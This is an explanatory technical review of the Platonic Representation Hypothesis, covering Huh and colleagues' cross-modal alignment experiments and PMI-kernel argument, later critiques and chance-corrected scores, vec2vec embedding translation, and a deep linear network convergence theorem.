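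Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and k = 10, so the chance level was about 0.01. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models included image classifiers, masked autoencoders, CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

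The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. CLIP matched the language models most closely, as we would expect of a model that learns from captions. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more of 19 classification tasks were also more similar to each other.

However, the scores across modalities reached only 0.16, which means that even the best-matched models shared fewer than two of ten neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

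### From co-occurrence to a shared kernel

Huh and colleagues make the formal argument for an idealised world, which they offer as one candidate for what models converge to. The world is a sequence of discrete events. Each event has exactly one image and one caption, and different events have different images and captions. Two events are "nearby" if they occur within a fixed window of time. Let P(a) be the probability of event a, and P(a, b) the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby events consists of a and b.

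A contrastive learner sees two observations and has to tell whether they come from nearby events or from two independent draws. It uses a single encoder f and scores the pair by f(a)ᵀf(b). If a share π of the training pairs come from nearby events, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that a pair is one of them:

log [πP(a, b) / ((1 − π)P(a)P(b))] = PMI(a, b) + c

Here PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] is the pointwise mutual information, which is positive when two events occur together more often than chance would predict. The constant c is log [π/(1 − π)]. The loss is lowest when the score equals the log-odds, so at the optimum

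f(a)ᵀf(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

Huh and colleagues derive the same result, up to an overall scale, for learners that pick the true partner from among decoys. In that case, the constant doesn't depend on a and is the same for every event, because swapping a and b doesn't change the score.

Because each event has its own image and its own caption, two images occur together exactly as often as the events they depict, and so do the captions of those events. The image learner and the caption learner therefore have the same PMI table, so at their optima their kernels can differ only by a constant.

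### From equal kernels to a rotation

Take three equally common events: a cat, a dog and a truck. Near a cat, the other event is a cat with probability 0.6, a dog with 0.3 and a truck with 0.1. Near a dog, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and near a truck they are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The squared distance between two embeddings is

‖f(a) − f(b)‖² = PMI(a, a) + PMI(b, b) − 2 PMI(a, b)

The constant c cancels, so cat and dog are 1.18 apart and each is 1.97 from truck. Any learner that reaches the optimum must place the three events at the corners of this triangle, whether it learned from images or from captions. Two sets of points with the same pairwise distances can differ only by a rotation or reflection and a shift.

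If the constants are equal too, there is no shift. The squared length of any weighted sum Σwᵢf(xᵢ) is Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼf(xᵢ)ᵀf(xⱼ), which depends only on the kernel. Mapping each embedding in one model to its counterpart in the other therefore preserves the lengths of these sums, so the map is a rotation or reflection. This step requires no diversity condition, and the models may have different widths.

This conclusion is stronger than the linear identifiability theorem's. As with the N-pair loss, one encoder supplies both sides of the inner product, so it can't stretch one side and shrink the other.

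The argument thus predicts that all distances agree. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the nearest-neighbour score is a weaker test, because it depends only on which points are neighbours, not on how far apart they are. Huh and colleagues chose this score after CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even within one modality. They reason that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. But their formal argument fixes every entry of the kernel, including the entries for unrelated things.

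### What the linear theorem leaves out

The linear identifiability theorem doesn't by itself imply convergence across modalities. Its premise is that two models assign equal probabilities to the same outputs. Pairing images with captions gives a language model and an image classifier matching inputs, but one predicts tokens and the other predicts labels, so the premise doesn't apply. Each model's embedding is a linear function of log-ratios of its own output probabilities. After "a dog on the", the language model's log-ratios compare "beach" with "sofa", while the classifier's may compare breeds of dog, and nothing requires one set to be a linear function of the other.

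In the idealised world, observations correspond one-to-one with events, which fills this gap. An image and its caption identify the same event, and both learners predict which events occur near it, so their conditional distributions are equal once we rename the outputs. If each learner uses separate encoders for the two observations in a co-occurring pair, the ordinary theorem implies that the learners agree up to a linear map, given enough diversity, and using a single encoder narrows this to a rotation. The argument therefore depends mainly on the assumption that observations correspond one-to-one with events.

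### Objections to the premises

Real captions leave out some of what images show. Suppose the captions in the example use "pet" for both the cat and the dog. The caption learner has only two points, 1.89 apart, while the image learner still has three. Merging the cat and the dog also changes the distance to the truck. The two learners must also use matching windows, because frames within a second of each other have different co-occurrence statistics from sentences within a page of each other.

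Huh and colleagues accept that their proof holds strictly only for one-to-one observations. For example, language may be unable to convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and it is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker hypothesis, that the information two modalities share and each model's capacity together limit how well the models can align. To test this, they had a language model summarise detailed image descriptions at several lengths, and found that longer summaries aligned better with the images. This supports the claim that alignment has a cap, but not that the cap would ever rise close to 1.

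An optimum may also not exist. Most pairs of events in a large world never occur together, so their PMI is minus infinity. Even a finite PMI table may not be a table of inner products. In the three-event example, it becomes one only if c is at least 0.35. For a learner that classifies pairs, the share of positive pairs determines c, so more than about 59 per cent of the training pairs would have to be positive. The loss with decoys avoids this problem because it leaves c free.

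Huh and colleagues prove that an exact solution exists if the world is smooth enough, but their condition is very restrictive. With 1,000 equally common events, each with a 50% chance of occurring next to itself, all PMI values between different events would have to lie within about 0.007 of each other. Every event would then be almost equally far from every other, and the kernel would contain hardly any structure to converge on. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the three-event example violates it and still has a solution. Huh and colleagues call the condition "somewhat strict" and expect approximate solutions to be enough for convergence. But the best approximation depends on the model's width and on how the loss weights each pair, and both can differ between modalities.

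Real networks don't reach their optimum, and near-optimal models can have quite different representations. Huh and colleagues name three pressures that might still make representations converge: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to contain the best representation, and deep networks are biased toward simple solutions. Linearly equivalent versions of a model make the same predictions and support the same linear readouts, so only the third pressure could favour one version over another.

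The language models in the experiments predict the next token and have separate embeddings and unembeddings. Huh and colleagues cite the identifiability theorem of Roeder and colleagues, among other work, to support the view that predictive models also learn co-occurrence, but that theorem does not determine the kernel.

Their study of colour is more direct evidence. They computed the PMI of colours from nearby pixels in small photographs, and took embeddings of 20 colour words from two language models, one contrastive and one trained to fill in blanks. After rotation and rescaling, all three layouts of the colours resembled their arrangement in human perception. But the layouts were compared by eye, and colour is a favourable case because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

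*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This is a fair criticism of the informal statement of the hypothesis, but not of the formal argument, which is stated in terms of a specific kernel. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) restates the hypothesis with a shared latent space and one generator per modality, and assumes that learning inverts the generators. This version is a claim about structural identifiability, and needs the same kind of assumptions about the data as other recovery theorems.

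### Correcting the scores for chance

Larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to convergence. Width inflates CKA when there are few inputs, and depth inflates any score taken from the best-matching pair of layers. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 have 768 such pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is well above a typical one.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for both effects by shuffling the captions and repeating the whole search over layers. If τ is the value that only 5 per cent of shuffled searches exceed, a raw score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. The paper applies this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same kind of data as the original study. The table shows how strongly each score correlates with the language models' ranking by ability.

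| Score | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (error after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after correction. The paper concludes that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and calls this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It presents this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since equal kernels would imply equal neighbours. But the formal argument predicts equal distances, so the result is evidence against it.

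The contrast between local and global agreement is harder to interpret because the scores differ in more than scale. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that CKA uses the size of similarities, while the nearest-neighbour score uses only their order. The results may reflect this difference as much as any difference of scale.

### Larger collections of images and captions

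An image's ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 make up 1 per cent of the collection and need not be very similar to the image. If only one other image shows a car, the two car images will be neighbours in both modalities, whatever the make or pose of the cars. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. For DINOv2 and a language model from the OpenLLaMA family, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. When they kept k at 1 per cent of the collection, the score remained stable.

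A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level in a collection of 15 million, so the models do share something. Some decline is unavoidable unless two models agree perfectly, because neighbours in a dense collection lie close together and small differences can reorder them. The more important result is therefore that pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same large collections.

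Koepke and colleagues argue from these results that the "local" agreement that survived correction is the same coarse overlap that global scores detect, because it came from neighbourhoods of about 1 per cent. *From Plato to Aristotle* also indicates how coarse a correspondence between images and captions can be. It reports that on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, a query's true partner ranked behind 15 per cent of the candidates on average, compared with 0.06 per cent for CLIP. With 5,000 candidates, that would mean ranking behind 750 others instead of 3.

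The trend with model quality is also less clear in newer models, and it depends on how ability is measured. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs and extended the line fitted to the original models. When they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' alignment worse than a simple average would have, and alignment seemed to level off. When they used text prediction or a test of everyday common sense, as in the original study, the trend partly continued. Huh and colleagues had already found a curved relation for mathematics problems, so a straight line predicts alignment poorly there.

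The researchers then tested whether better captions would close the gap. They had a language model write descriptions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs, and measured alignment between models as the rank correlation of their pairwise distances. Alignment between image and text rose with description length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. It reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the alignment between vision models, or 83 to 92 per cent when measured by CKA, which depends mostly on a few large components.

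Koepke and colleagues conclude that both modalities encode fine detail but organise it differently. Missing information could still explain part of the gap, because close agreement between language models about the captions doesn't show that the captions contain the visual detail that the image models use. The conclusion is also less certain because agreement between image and text, as a share of the agreement between vision models, was larger among photographs of the same class (77 to 85 per cent) than among all photographs together. We would expect a smaller share within a class if the modalities disagreed mainly about fine detail.

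They also gave each image several captions, or each caption several images, and the scores fell. They attribute the drop to the score itself, because when a caption has several images, an image's nearest neighbours may be other images of that caption, which have no counterpart on the text side.

### Translating embeddings without pairs

The premises of the formal argument are more plausible for models of a single modality. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, share enough geometry to allow translation between their embeddings without any matched examples. They call the idea that they do the strong Platonic hypothesis, though it covers only models with the same modality and training objective.

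Vec2vec takes embeddings of one set of texts from the first model and embeddings of a different set from the second. It learns a translator that produces vectors a second network can't distinguish from real embeddings. Translating a vector into the other model's space and back must return the original, and translation should preserve inner products. If the two clouds of embeddings have the same irregular shape, few maps can satisfy all these conditions.

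Jha and colleagues trained on a million short passages per model, drawn from Wikipedia answers to search queries. The table shows how often a translated vector was closer to the target model's embedding of the same text than to its embedding of any other text in the batch. Each batch of search data had 8,192 texts, so guessing would almost never succeed.

| From | To | Search data, untranslated | Search data, translated | Tweets, translated | Medical records, translated |
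|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | GTR | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| GTR | E5 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| GTE | Granite | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| GTE | E5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Stella | GTE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first three rows are strong evidence of shared geometry, because the translator was trained without being given matching pairs of vectors. The last two rows are not strong evidence, because those models' vectors already match without translation. GTE, E5 and Stella all build on BERT and may have inherited a common coordinate system from it.

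The failures on medical records suggest that the translator learned a map suited to the training texts rather than a relation that holds everywhere. A rotation between the two models would have worked on those records too. The translator is also nonlinear, so its success doesn't show that the relation is linear, let alone a rotation. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) attempts the same task with linear transformations, which is closer to what the theory predicts. Jha and colleagues also kept the best of several training runs because training was unstable.

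### Convergence from training dynamics

Convergence might also come from how networks train. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) explains a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn.

In the simplest case, each network has two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂. It receives Zx as input, where Z is an invertible matrix specific to its modality, and both networks learn the same noisy target Vx + ε. The hidden representation is Hx, with H = W₁Z, and the loss is lowest when W₂H = V. Replacing H with TH and W₂ with W₂T⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible T, so most minima of the loss give the two networks different kernels, much as linearly equivalent models do.

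Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random sample, and Ziyin and Chuang model the effect as a small penalty on the average squared gradient. Among the minima of the loss, training then selects those with the smallest penalty. If the inputs and the noise have equal variance in every direction, the penalty for two layers is proportional to

α‖W₂‖² + β‖H‖²

where ‖·‖² again sums the squared entries, and α and β are positive numbers. The matrix Z affects only α. If V is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the minimum has H proportional to a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, up to a rotation. A different Z changes only the overall scale of H, so the two networks have the same kernel apart from that scale. The full theorem extends this to networks of different depths and to every pair of their layers.

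Small changes to the set-up break the result. Weight decay penalises W₁ = HZ⁻¹ instead of H, so the solution depends on Z again. With infinitely small steps and no sampling noise, the solution depends on the initial weights. The result also fails if each network's input has features of its own that affect the targets, or if the two networks learn differently transformed targets. Ziyin and Chuang list further exceptions, such as training that gets stuck before reaching the minimum.

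The theorem therefore doesn't explain why image and language models would converge. Those models learn different targets, usually with weight decay, and assuming that Z is invertible is another version of the one-to-one assumption. The theorem does show that training can single out one kernel where the loss allows infinitely many. If something similar happens in softmax models, separately trained networks could have matching distances and cosines, which the linear theorem doesn't guarantee. Ziyin and Chuang leave the extension to nonlinear networks for later work.
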